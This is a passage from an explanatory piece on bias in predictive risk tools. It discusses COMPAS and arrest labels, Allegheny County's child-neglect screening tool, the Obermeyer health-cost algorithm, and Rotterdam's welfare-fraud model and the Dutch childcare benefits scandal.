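For these crimes, arrests understate offending by Black people more than offending by white people, the opposite of what critics of over-policing might expect. Much of the difference comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 per cent led to an arrest and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

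Drug and traffic offences probably show the reverse pattern, since ample evidence shows that minorities face a higher risk of arrest for them. COMPAS's general score covers violent and non-violent offences together, so the errors could partly cancel out or add up to a bias in either direction. The 16 states do not include Florida, and the data leave out unreported crimes. Nobody can therefore say how much of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent in Broward County reflects a difference in behaviour.

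Every test described so far can also fail to detect bias in the label. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 400 reoffend. Police arrest 75 per cent of the reoffenders in group A and 50 per cent in group B, making 300 new arrests in A and 200 in B. Measured against arrests, a tool that predicted every one correctly would have perfect precision and no errors, and it would meet all of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. Yet it would flag 50 per cent more people in A than in B, although the groups reoffend equally, and would miss 25 per cent of reoffenders in A and 50 per cent in B.

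Researchers can partly address this problem by calculating how biased the label would have to be to overturn a result. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Max G'Sell did this in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020). They found that a small racial difference in the chance of arrest could fully explain why one sentencing tool's scores seemed miscalibrated. For COMPAS, they found that the disparities could be worse when measured against actual offending than against arrests, even if both groups offended at the same rate.

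### Past arrests as a feature

Arrest records also supply many of the features that these tools use. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who recalled that three past arrests suggested only that a Black man had been living in the city, but that a white man was "really bad news". A tool that gives both men the same points for their arrests does not account for this difference.

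Pollanen models the consequences with a tool that counts ten risk markers, such as earlier arrests, in two groups. In each group, 3 per cent of people will commit a violent offence. Among those who will not, each marker is present in 15 per cent of people in the less policed group and 35 per cent in the more policed group. The tool flags 62 per cent of future offenders in both groups, but its precision is 64 per cent in the less policed group and 11 per cent in the other. Changing the threshold cannot restore the information that the extra markers obscure. Pollanen assumes that policing adds markers only to people who will not offend. Relaxing this assumption narrows the gap in precision only from about sixfold to fivefold.

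He also reanalysed COMPAS's score for violent reoffending. White defendants averaged 1.96 risk factors and had a false positive rate of 4.9 per cent, while Black defendants averaged 3.54 and had a rate of 14.2 per cent. These results fit the model but do not prove that policing caused the difference, since the data cannot separate the effects of heavier policing from those of more offending.

Overall, 47 per cent of the people flagged as high-risk for violence were later arrested for a violent crime, compared with a base rate of 17.3 per cent in the dataset. Both figures may be too high, because Barenstein found the same cut-off mistake in ProPublica's file on violent crime. Before trial, the base rate is usually only 2 to 5 per cent. Among 1,000 defendants with a base rate of 3 per cent, a tool as good as COMPAS would correctly flag about 12 of the 30 who are later arrested for a violent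 crime and wrongly flag about 89 others, giving it a precision of 12 per cent. A judge who detained everyone flagged would lock up eight or nine people to prevent one violent offence, even if the tool treated every group alike.

### One county's records as a standard test

After ProPublica published its data, researchers began using it to test new methods for making algorithms fairer. Bao and colleagues advise against using the data as a general benchmark. Besides the problems with arrests, the race categories are unreliable, and the two-year follow-up includes arrests made after a defendant's case had closed, although the county used the score for decisions before trial.

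Bao and colleagues blame computer science conference practices. Authors may have less than a week after receiving reviews to add an experiment, so they choose a free dataset that earlier papers used. Some never learn what its columns mean. One of Bao's co-authors had repeatedly reviewed papers that treated a high-risk score as the outcome a defendant would want, because the dataset codes it as "positive". Bao and colleagues recommend working with criminal justice researchers, or using a well-designed simulation when the aim is only to demonstrate a method.

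Researchers still use the Broward records despite the criticism. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticism but uses the data to allow comparison with Kleinberg and colleagues' earlier work. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses the data more suitably, to test whether models trained to predict rearrest are better at predicting a defendant's race, or whether the person is under 25, than at predicting rearrest. But *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) uses the records as a test case for code written by language models, and describes the label as showing whether a person reoffended.

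## Child protection, housing and benefit eligibility: what the systems in Eubanks's book were built on

In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks describes three systems used in public services. One handled benefit claims in Indiana, one ranked homeless people in Los Angeles, and one scores reports of child neglect in and around Pittsburgh. She treats all three as new ways of managing the poor, but only the Pittsburgh system was trained on past cases.

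### Indiana's "failure to cooperate"

In December 2006 Indiana hired a group of companies led by IBM to automate claims for food stamps, cash benefits and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The ten-year contract was worth more than $1 billion. Until then, claimants had dealt with a caseworker in their own county. Under the new system they applied online or by telephone, sent their documents to a central site and spoke to whichever call centre worker was free.

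Fixed rules set out which steps a claimant had to complete and by when. If a document went missing or a claimant missed an appointment, the state could refuse the claim for "failure to cooperate", even if the mistake was its own. Eubanks describes Omega Young, who missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid because she was in hospital with cancer. She had called to explain, but the state cut off her benefits, and she won her appeal the day after she died.

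Eubanks reports that Indiana denied more than a million applications between 2006 and 2008, 54 per cent more than in the previous three years. The new system can't explain the whole increase, because the first counties switched to it only in late 2007 and a recession soon brought more applicants. But complaints about the system were serious enough that Governor Mitch Daniels, who had championed the project, cancelled the IBM contract in October 2009. The state and IBM sued each other, and in 2016 Indiana's Supreme Court ruled that IBM had materially breached the contract.

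The system was as opaque, widespread and damaging as the models O'Neil criticises, but it had no training data to correct. Its rules treated an incomplete file as a refusal to cooperate, and claimants no longer had a caseworker who might have recognised that they were not refusing.

### A questionnaire for homeless people in Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, outreach workers used a long questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to ask homeless people about illness, emergency room visits, contact with the police, self-harm and sex work. The answers produced a score of up to 17. People with high scores had priority for permanent housing with support services, while those with low scores could expect little or nothing. The questionnaire's designers drew on medical research into deaths among homeless people, but decided themselves how many points each answer was worth.

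A score like this can have measurement bias without any machine learning. Someone who fears the police may lose points by not telling a stranger about breaking the law, and someone who avoids hospitals will lose points by reporting fewer emergency visits than an equally ill person who goes often. Later research in several parts of the United States found that Black people scored lower on average than white people, and The Markup reported in 2023 that Black and Latino people in Los Angeles also received lower scores. A lower average doesn't prove that the questions were biased, since the groups could differ in health. To find out, researchers need a measure of health that doesn't depend on the interview.

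The questionnaire's developer announced in 2020 that it would phase out the tool. Los Angeles worked with university researchers on a replacement, the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool. Better questions can change who gets priority for housing, but Eubanks's main complaint was that the city had far too few homes for the people waiting.

### How the Allegheny tool scores a family

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million residents. State law requires its child protection agency to investigate reports that allege abuse. About 85 per cent of reports mainly allege neglect, and for these a screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor approves the decision. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Rhema Vaithianathan, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues built for the county.

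The tool draws on a county database that links 21 sources, including child protection files, jail bookings and publicly funded treatment for mental illness and addiction, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Screeners could already look up this information before 2016, but they had little guidance on how to use it, and the county could not tell whether they had looked.

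The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, examined data very similar to those used to train the tool's second version. The data came from reports made between 2010 and 2014 and contained roughly 800 variables. The developers trained and tested the model on the reports that screeners had chosen to investigate. This creates selection bias, because nobody knows what investigating the other reports would have found.

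The model estimates each child's chance of entering foster care within two years if the county investigates. The developers ranked these estimates and divided them into 20 equal bands, so a score of 20 means a child's estimated risk would have been in the top 5 per cent of the test data. Fewer than half of the children with that score enter foster care.

Screeners see only the highest score in the household. If it is 18 or more and the family has a child under about 16, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor overrules the notice. A low-risk notice recommends against an investigation. For families in between, the screener sees the number and decides whether the county should investigate. The investigators who visit families do not see the score.

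### Families who use public services

Eubanks's main objection is that the county's records mostly describe poor people. A family with money can pay for a private therapist, a nanny or a private addiction clinic, and none of them report to the county's database. She argues that the tool therefore treats raising children in poverty as bad parenting.

Suppose two mothers have the same depression, and one goes to a publicly funded clinic while the other sees a private therapist. Only the first mother's treatment appears in the county's data. Youth Today reports the ACLU's finding that using the county's behavioural health services could add up to three points to a child's score. If the second mother's child scores 15, the screener decides whether to investigate, but the first mother's child could score 18, which makes an investigation the default.

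The first version of the tool also used records of public assistance. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers dropped these records and added birth records in the second version, released in late 2018. This partly answers Eubanks's criticism, since families of every income have birth records. But the ACLU found that the training data for the second version still included behavioural health and jail records.

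The county defends its use of such data on grounds of accuracy. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with two ethicists who saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". Poverty may also be a real cause of neglect, and if so, information about it could help find children in danger. But if officials watch poor families more closely, they will find more reasons to remove their children. Testing the model's predictions against past removals would then make the records look more informative than they are.

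The developers' later work suggests that a tool may not need such extensive records. Their model for a county in Colorado used fewer kinds of data and left out disability as well as race, but it was trained on about 500,000 records from across the state. Between a child who later entered foster care and one who did not, it would score the first higher 76 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the Allegheny tool. This comparison is rough because the counties differ in other ways.

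### Removal from home as a stand-in for harm

The tool is meant to help protect children from harm, but the county has no complete record of which children suffered harm. The first version therefore used two models to predict proxies for harm. One predicted whether someone would report a child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other predicted whether the child would enter foster care if the county did investigate. Screeners saw the higher of the two scores. Later versions predict only foster care.

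A second report is a poor proxy because it depends on the people around a family. Anonymous callers made 12.5 per cent of neglect reports between 2010 and 2019, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Two reports from a neighbour with a grudge could produce the same label as reports from two worried teachers.

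Foster care is a stronger sign of danger, since a court has to order it. But a placement still reflects what officials decided, and any bias in their decisions goes into the labels. The tool can also affect the outcome it predicts. The agency is more likely to investigate a child with a high score, and an investigation can lead to a removal that confirms the score. If the developers later train a new version on such cases, they create a feedback loop.

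The best-known example of a badly chosen target comes from health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used this as a measure of how ill they were. Because Black patients had poorer access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

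Suppose two patients are equally ill, and the software correctly predicts that one patient's care will cost $8,000 and the other's $6,000. If the cut-off for extra help is $7,000, only the first patient gets it. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those the software selected for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this would rise to 46.5 per cent if patients with the same score were equally ill whatever their race.

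The costs were already accurate, so better cost records would not have helped. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the problem because they also had diagnoses and test results. Allegheny County has no equally direct measure of neglect. The cost data understated the needs of people who received little care, whereas the county's files may overstate the risk in families who use many public services.

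### One score for a whole household

The developers also had to decide how to present the scores. In an example from the ACLU audit, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15, with scores of 5, 10 and 18. Someone reports a concern about the youngest, and the screener sees the high-risk notice even though that child has a low score. County policy already required screeners to consider every child in a household, but they could have done so with three separate scores.

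Using the highest score makes large families look riskier. If each child had a 15 per cent chance of scoring 18 or more, and siblings' scores were independent, a family with three children would have a 39 per cent chance of triggering the notice, compared with 15 per cent for a family with one child. Siblings tend to have similar scores, so the real difference is smaller. But Rittenhouse and colleagues found that reports involving Black children tend to list more children, so the rule probably affects Black families more.

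The ACLU found that the household rule classed 33 per cent of Black households as high-risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households. A larger share of Black families therefore face an investigation by default. The underlying risks may differ, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gap is unjustified. The county did not comment on the findings before the audit came out.

### What screeners did with the scores

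Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions screeners and supervisors made between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool scored 15 or higher. According to their original paper, the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates of Black and white children, and the workers reduced it to 9.

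The county then told the researchers that their dataset contained errors and sent a corrected one. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*.

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
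| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The main finding still held, but the comparison between the tool and the workers is less even than it first seemed. In the corrected data, relying on the tool alone would have meant investigating 59 per cent of Black and white children, while the workers investigated 47 per cent. A higher cut-off would have brought these totals closer and might have changed the gap.

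In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers for 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4 per cent and the workers for 50.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate, which weakens the county's argument for using the tool's wide range of data. They also doubt that the test is fair to the workers, who were not trying to predict foster care two years ahead.

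Interviews help explain why the workers produced a smaller gap. The workers looked at the whole report, including details the model did not have, and made allowances for what they saw as the model's weaknesses. Earlier, a technical fault had made the tool display some wrong scores, which provided a natural test of their judgment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, and found no sign that they overruled the tool in a way that made racial inequality worse.

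### Before and after 2016

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool was meant to be used alongside human screeners. They compared the screeners' decisions before and after the county introduced it, using 79,725 neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports involving white children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller.

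This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result. Before 2016, screeners were more likely to investigate Black families than white families whose records would have produced the same score. The high-risk notice made an investigation the default for both. Among reports with scores of 18 or more, the gap shrank by 6.0 points, about two thirds of its original size. A tool that gives Black families higher scores on average can still reduce inequality if screeners had previously treated similar Black and white families differently.

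The racial gap in removals within three months of a report also fell by about 1.7 percentage points, or nearly half. Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports as a comparison group to separate the tool's effect from other changes, since the county investigates those reports whatever their score. The estimate is fairly uncertain, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about 6 per cent of the time.

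A smaller gap could mean that the county was overlooking more Black children in danger, so Rittenhouse and colleagues also looked for missed cases. After the tool was introduced, the share of reports that were not investigated but were followed by a removal within six months fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent for Black children and from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent for white children. The share of all reports that led to an investigation but no confirmed allegation fell from 25 to 20 per cent for Black children and from 22 to 18 per cent for white children.

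These results are encouraging, but other changes around 2016 could have contributed to them. The overall racial gap in investigations also widened again in later years, although the improvement among high-risk reports lasted. Two of the three researchers built the tool, as they disclose. The researchers identify missed cases by looking for children later removed from their homes, so their test can't detect harm that the county didn't notice.

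The county had also commissioned an independent evaluation, published in 2019, that was less positive. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the tool improved the accuracy of decisions to investigate but may have slightly reduced the accuracy of decisions not to. It reduced the racial gap in investigations but possibly widened the gap in accuracy. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) adds that part of the improvement in accuracy faded over time.

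### A randomised trial in Colorado

A trial in Colorado avoided two of these problems by choosing families at random and measuring harm with hospital records. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes the trial, which covered 4,681 children and tested a related tool by Vaithianathan and colleagues between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. They could see the tool's score, from 1 to 20, for only about half of the families, chosen at random.

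Children whose scores the workers could see had 21 per cent fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. Chance would produce a difference that large about 7 per cent of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, and that result was somewhat stronger. The overall number of investigations did not change, so the workers seem to have become better at choosing which cases to investigate.

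Workers with the tool did not do this by investigating the children with the highest scores, many of whom already had open cases or had recently been investigated. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score gave workers a quick summary of a family's past and left them more time to discuss what was happening now. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone.

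The trial is much weaker evidence about race, because it included only 170 Black children. Without the tool, Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the rates were about the same. Some groups in this comparison had little more than 20 children, so the exact size of the change is unreliable. Gaps in hospital visits between richer and poorer children, and between ethnic groups, also seemed to shrink, but this could have been due to chance. An earlier version of the paper called that result highly significant because of a software error.

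Workers elsewhere may pay less attention to the scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle, and they seldom changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they often said that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's past.

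### The tool in 2026

Parents have little chance to challenge a score. In 2021 Allegheny County took a seven-month-old girl from Andrew and Lauren Hackney after a hospital treated her for dehydration. Lauren has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and Andrew has lasting damage from a stroke. Their lawyer says in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* that a caseworker told them "the machine" had labelled them high-risk. If so, the caseworker had learned a score they were not supposed to see. The lawyer complained to the US Department of Justice and says it opened an investigation in February 2023 into possible discrimination against disabled parents.

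Putnam-Hornstein replied that every child welfare risk assessment she knew of, including those on paper, considered parents' mental health and drug use. That is a fair point about what screeners need to know, but it does not address the complaint that the county's data include these problems mainly when the public pays for treatment.

Allegheny County has kept its screening tool. Oregon stopped using a similar one in 2022 and California abandoned plans for one, both partly because of concerns about race. In October 2026, the county's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described the score as an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model was trained to predict removal from home.

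## Welfare fraud in Rotterdam: a model trained on people already investigated

Rotterdam, the second-largest city in the Netherlands, also trained a model on the results of its own investigations. About 30,000 of its residents receive welfare benefits. From 2017 to 2021 the city used the model to estimate which of them were receiving money they were not entitled to, and investigated people with high scores. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over its development in 2018.

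Outsiders know this model unusually well. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, asked governments across Europe for the code, models and training data behind systems like it, and only Rotterdam gave it full access to a model. The city refused to release the training data but sent charts of the data in a web file, and the file's source code accidentally included the real records, without names or postcodes. Lighthouse analysed the system with the magazine WIRED, and the Pulitzer Center also carries their joint article as *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

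Some investigations were only checks of bank statements or proof of address. Others involved home visits in which officers reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Even small errors could lead the city to cut someone's benefits or demand money back. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, from 2018 onwards the city investigated thousands of people with high scores and ended the benefits of hundreds.

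### How 500 decision trees produce a score

The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and the length of a person's last relationship. It combined them with decision trees. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and each answer determines the next question. After at most nine questions, the tree assigns the person a number. Rotterdam used gradient boosting, a method that builds trees one after another so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. For a yes-or-no label, the usual formula for combining 500 trees is:

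score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + v₁ + v₂ + … + v₅₀₀)))

The values v₁ to v₅₀₀ come from the trees. The constant b sets the starting score to the share of training cases labeled "unlawful". In Rotterdam that share was about half, so b would be close to 0 and the starting score close to 0.5. If a person's 500 values add up to 0.2, their score is 0.55.

Because each answer changes the later questions, the same trait can raise one person's score and lower another's. For example, a tree might use data about children for women and about language skills for men. This makes it hard to explain a score to the person who received it.

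The city ranked all recipients and treated the top tenth as high-risk. That would be 3,000 people, but the city usually investigated only about 1,000 to 1,500 a year, partly because it skipped people it had checked recently.

### Who entered the training data

The training data covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated. Some had been chosen at random. Others were the subject of anonymous tips or belonged to a group the city had decided to check that year, such as all men in one postcode area. The city rebuilt the model every year with the results of recent investigations, including those the model had prompted.

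About half of the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with 21 per cent in a random sample. This difference inflates the scores. If it were the only difference between the training data and the city's other recipients, someone with a score of 0.55 would have about a 25 per cent chance of having broken the rules, but the same people would still be at the top of the list.

The order can change when different groups are selected for the data in different ways. In this invented example, men and women break the rules equally often, but the city checks men at random and investigates women only after tips. Neighbours report 120 of the women who broke the rules and 80 of those who did not.

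| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit recipients | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| People who broke the rules | 400 (20%) | 400 (20%) |
| People investigated | 400 | 200 |
| Violations found | 80 (20%) | 120 (60%) |

A model trained on these 600 cases will predict that women are three times as likely as men to break the rules, although every label is correct. Suppose the city then investigates 400 more women because of their scores and finds that 80 of them broke the rules, which matches the true rate of 20 per cent. The rate for women in the training data falls to 200 out of 600, or 33 per cent. After another 400 investigations it falls to 28 per cent. The false link weakens, but women still rank above men, so the city keeps investigating women.

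The city could avoid this by training only on randomly chosen cases, or by adjusting for how each person entered the data. Rotterdam declined to tell the journalists in detail how it selected the people in its training data, so it is unclear which groups were affected.

The data also contained only 52 people under 27, when a proportionate number would have been about 880. Yet age was the strongest input, nearly three times as important as the next one, and younger people received higher scores. Even if the city had picked those 52 people at random, their rate of violations would have had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The journalists call the sample too small to be useful, which is a fair criticism of the scores for people under 27. But scores also fell with each further decade of age, and that pattern cannot come from those 52 people alone.

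The city's developers recognised the selection problem early. The Municipality of Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), a draft report on an earlier version, calls the training set biased and probably unrepresentative. The project team compared investigated people with all recipients and found statistically significant differences in 327 of 436 features. It judged only 33 large enough to matter much and went ahead.

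*Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*, an article in the Dutch local-government publication Gemeente.nu, suggests that the city should have used data on all benefit recipients. That would have required investigating every recipient to find out who had broken the rules, so a large random sample would have been the practical alternative.

### Mistakes, fraud and caseworkers' notes

The label "unlawful" covered every investigation that led the city to reclaim money, or to adjust or end a benefit. The records could not always prove intent, so the project team did not try to predict deliberate fraud. Someone who misunderstood a form could therefore get the same label as someone who had hidden a job.

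Rotterdam says many violations arise because recipients must immediately report small changes in their finances or living situation, through a process many of them do not understand. People who speak little Dutch may make more reporting mistakes. If so, the model's language inputs could help predict errors, but the city would be investigating people for fraud when they needed help with reporting.

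The developers did find and correct another fault. Their first dataset recorded people's details as they stood after the investigations had ended. A model trained on it associated living in "Suriname" or "Breda" with breaking the rules, but investigators had probably entered those places only after discovering where the people really lived. The team wrote a program called Tardis to reconstruct what the city had known just before each investigation.

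Caseworkers' impressions were harder to correct. In the version the journalists tested, 54 of the 315 inputs came from caseworkers' subjective judgments on matters such as a person's appearance or ability to influence others. The model recorded any written comment as 1 and a blank field as 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" and "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model would use their notes.

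In the earlier version, the most important feature measured how fully caseworkers had filled in the section on personal characteristics. Nearly all of the nine strongest features described the city's dealings with a person, such as the number of appointments in the past year. The project team asked whether people who had more contact with the city were more likely to commit fraud or only more likely to be caught. If they were only more likely to be caught, the labels had measurement bias, and these features helped the model reproduce it.

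### A test with randomly chosen people

In 2017 the city tested the earlier model on new cases. Investigators checked 151 people with high scores and 101 chosen at random, without knowing which group each person was in. They ended a benefit or reclaimed money in 40 per cent of the high-score cases and 31 per cent of the random ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 13 per cent of the time. They ended benefits in 23 per cent of the high-score cases and 9 per cent of the random ones, a gap that chance alone would produce much less often.

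The project team concluded that the model worked. But everyone in the high-score group already appeared in the city's fraud records, compared with 31 per cent of the random group. Some of those entries were only reports that nobody had investigated. The team warned that people would find it hard to clear themselves of an earlier suspicion, that new kinds of violation would go unnoticed, and that a self-reinforcing loop could develop. It suggested separate models for repeat offenders and for people who had never committed fraud.

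Among people with high scores, 8 per cent left welfare for work or study before the city could investigate them, compared with 3 per cent of the random group. Frequent contact with the city may have preceded new jobs as well as violations, but the developers had trained the model to predict only violations.

Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how Imane, who was born in Morocco, went through several investigations that damaged her health, although she had done nothing wrong. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) reports that two investigators questioned her in October 2021, a few weeks after abdominal surgery.

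According to internal documents, the later model performed 50 per cent better than random selection. If this refers to precision, about 32 of every 100 people it selected would have broken the rules, compared with 21 of every 100 chosen at random. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's test results for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". Her description is too harsh if the 50 per cent figure is right, but about two thirds of the people selected would still have done nothing wrong.

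### Changing one trait at a time

The journalists ran two kinds of test on the 2020–21 version. The first compared how often the model flagged existing groups, such as parents and people without children. Such groups also differ in other ways, so the second test changed one trait and kept the rest. To test gender, the journalists made one copy of the training data in which everyone was a man and another in which everyone was a woman, and then scored both. The model passes this test if:

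P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c)

Here d = 1 means the model rates someone high-risk, G is the trait under test, and C is all the other characteristics. The journalists set the high-risk threshold at the top tenth of scores in the training data. They repeated the tests on artificial records with similar patterns and got mostly similar results.

| Groups compared | Records used | How much more often the model flagged the first group |
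|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | Altered copies | 2.2 times |
| Language requirement not met and met | Real records | almost 2 times |
| Parents and people without children | Real records | just over 2 times |
| People with and without financial problems | Real records | more than 2 times |
| Mothers with financial problems and men with the opposite traits | Altered copies | almost 3 times |
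| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | Altered copies | more than 5 times |

Having a child explained only a small part of the gap between parents and others. In a copy of the data where everyone had one child, the model rated 9 per cent more people high-risk than the expected one in ten. Related traits, such as a past relationship, explained much of the rest.

By contrast, other traits, perhaps women's better Dutch, partly masked the effect of gender. Women's average score in the real records was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only gender from male to female raised the score by almost 0.02. Overall, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged.

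Many recipients had similar scores, so a small change in score could move someone far up the ranking. The journalists started with a typical male recipient, who ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, where 30,000 was the highest risk. Changing his gender moved him up 4,542 places. Adding two children raised the rank by another 2,134, a recent break-up after a long relationship by 3,267, and trouble paying bills by 1,959. The resulting single mother ranked 28,717th, in the highest-risk tenth. These ranks are approximate, because Lighthouse Reports had to simulate the city's 30,000 scores from their average and spread.

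The experiment shows that the model used these traits, but not that its scores were wrong for the groups, whose base rates may have differed. The city withheld the labels, so nobody could calculate false positive rates or precision for women, parents or people with poor Dutch. The altered copies also included some unlikely profiles, such as recipients over 60 with young children.

The results may not apply to every version of the model either. In the 2017 test, women made up 44 per cent of the high-score group but 58 per cent of the random group, so the earlier model seems to have selected women less often. About 70 per cent of the inputs were the same in the first and last versions, but the city retrained the model each year.

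The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin under Dutch equality law, so the case against the language inputs doesn't depend on these error rates alone. It is stronger than the case against age, which might have been a useful predictor if the training data had included enough young people.

### Rotterdam's attempts to remove the bias

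In 2021 the city's auditors, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, warned in *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy could act as a proxy. They found too few safeguards against biased results and could not trace how the developers had made ethical choices. That year Richard Moti, a city councillor, still insisted that the model's input and output were free of bias.

The model's code included a test for whether certain groups were over-represented among the highest scores. Rotterdam never ran it, but says it did similar checks, found bias and changed the selection of inputs four times. The city could not remove the bias and stopped using the model in 2021. It later accepted the journalists' main findings and agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it pointed out that some Dutch-born residents also have low literacy.

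The city first planned to replace the model with one "without any appearance of bias". But *Reexamining benefit recipients*, Rotterdam's entry in the national algorithm register, says it is currently not possible to develop a model that fits the city's policy. Amsterdam tried to solve a similar problem by correcting its training data.

Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that Rotterdam could have recognised the danger before using the model by examining the inputs and the history behind them. They connect the inputs on motherhood and past partners to an older Dutch suspicion of single migrant mothers. Reading the list of inputs would have raised questions, but the city would still have needed tests to find out how strongly each input affected the scores, and in which direction.

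Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation, asked an independent committee which inputs a city could justify. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) report in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* that the committee would allow profiling under strict conditions. It accepted age and missed appointments as inputs, but rejected gender, postcode, low literacy, number of children and professional appearance. It considered the type of model Rotterdam used too complex to explain, and recommended combining profiling with random samples. It also wanted cities to treat these checks more as a service for correcting errors, which would do less harm to people flagged wrongly if they got help with a form.

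### The childcare benefits scandal

Rotterdam's model attracted particular attention because the Dutch tax authority, which administers childcare benefits, had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Many had to repay sums they could not afford, and PS News (2023) describes evictions and financial ruin. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The tax authority used a machine-learning model, among other methods, to choose which parents to investigate. The model's inputs included income and whether the applicant was a Dutch national, so two parents with otherwise identical claims could get different scores because of their nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

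The tax authority also kept a register of suspected fraud, known as FSV, from 2013 to 2020. Van Schie and colleagues report that it held information about nationality, donations to mosques and people's "non-western appearance". They put the number of people wrongly accused at 26,000. The register recorded officials' suspicions and did not learn a rule as a model does, although journalists and researchers often discuss the two together. Removing nationality from the model would therefore have left those suspicions in the register.

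Sources disagree about how much of the harm came from the model. El Aazani and colleagues say that discriminatory profiling algorithms played a part, while Lighthouse Reports says the extent of the model's role is unclear. The tax authority also selected parents in other ways, for instance by investigating everyone who used a particular childcare agency.

The law and its interpretation explain much of the financial damage. For years the tax authority demanded back the whole allowance if parents could not prove that they had paid their share of the childcare costs. Suppose a parent received €10,000 and could not account for €500. The parent owed the full €10,000, while a proportionate rule might have required about €500. That parent could have been ruined even if the model had been perfectly accurate. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 criticised ministers, parliament and the administrative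 courts as well as the tax authority.

But this does not excuse the use of the model or the register, because profiling influenced which families the tax authority investigated, while the repayment rule determined how much they could lose. The government set up a compensation scheme for the parents, but a payment years later could not undo an eviction. Other Dutch authorities continued to profile people after the scandal. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) offers officials, lawyers and judges arguments for challenging the practice.

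## Welfare fraud in Sweden, France and Britain: checking models against random samples

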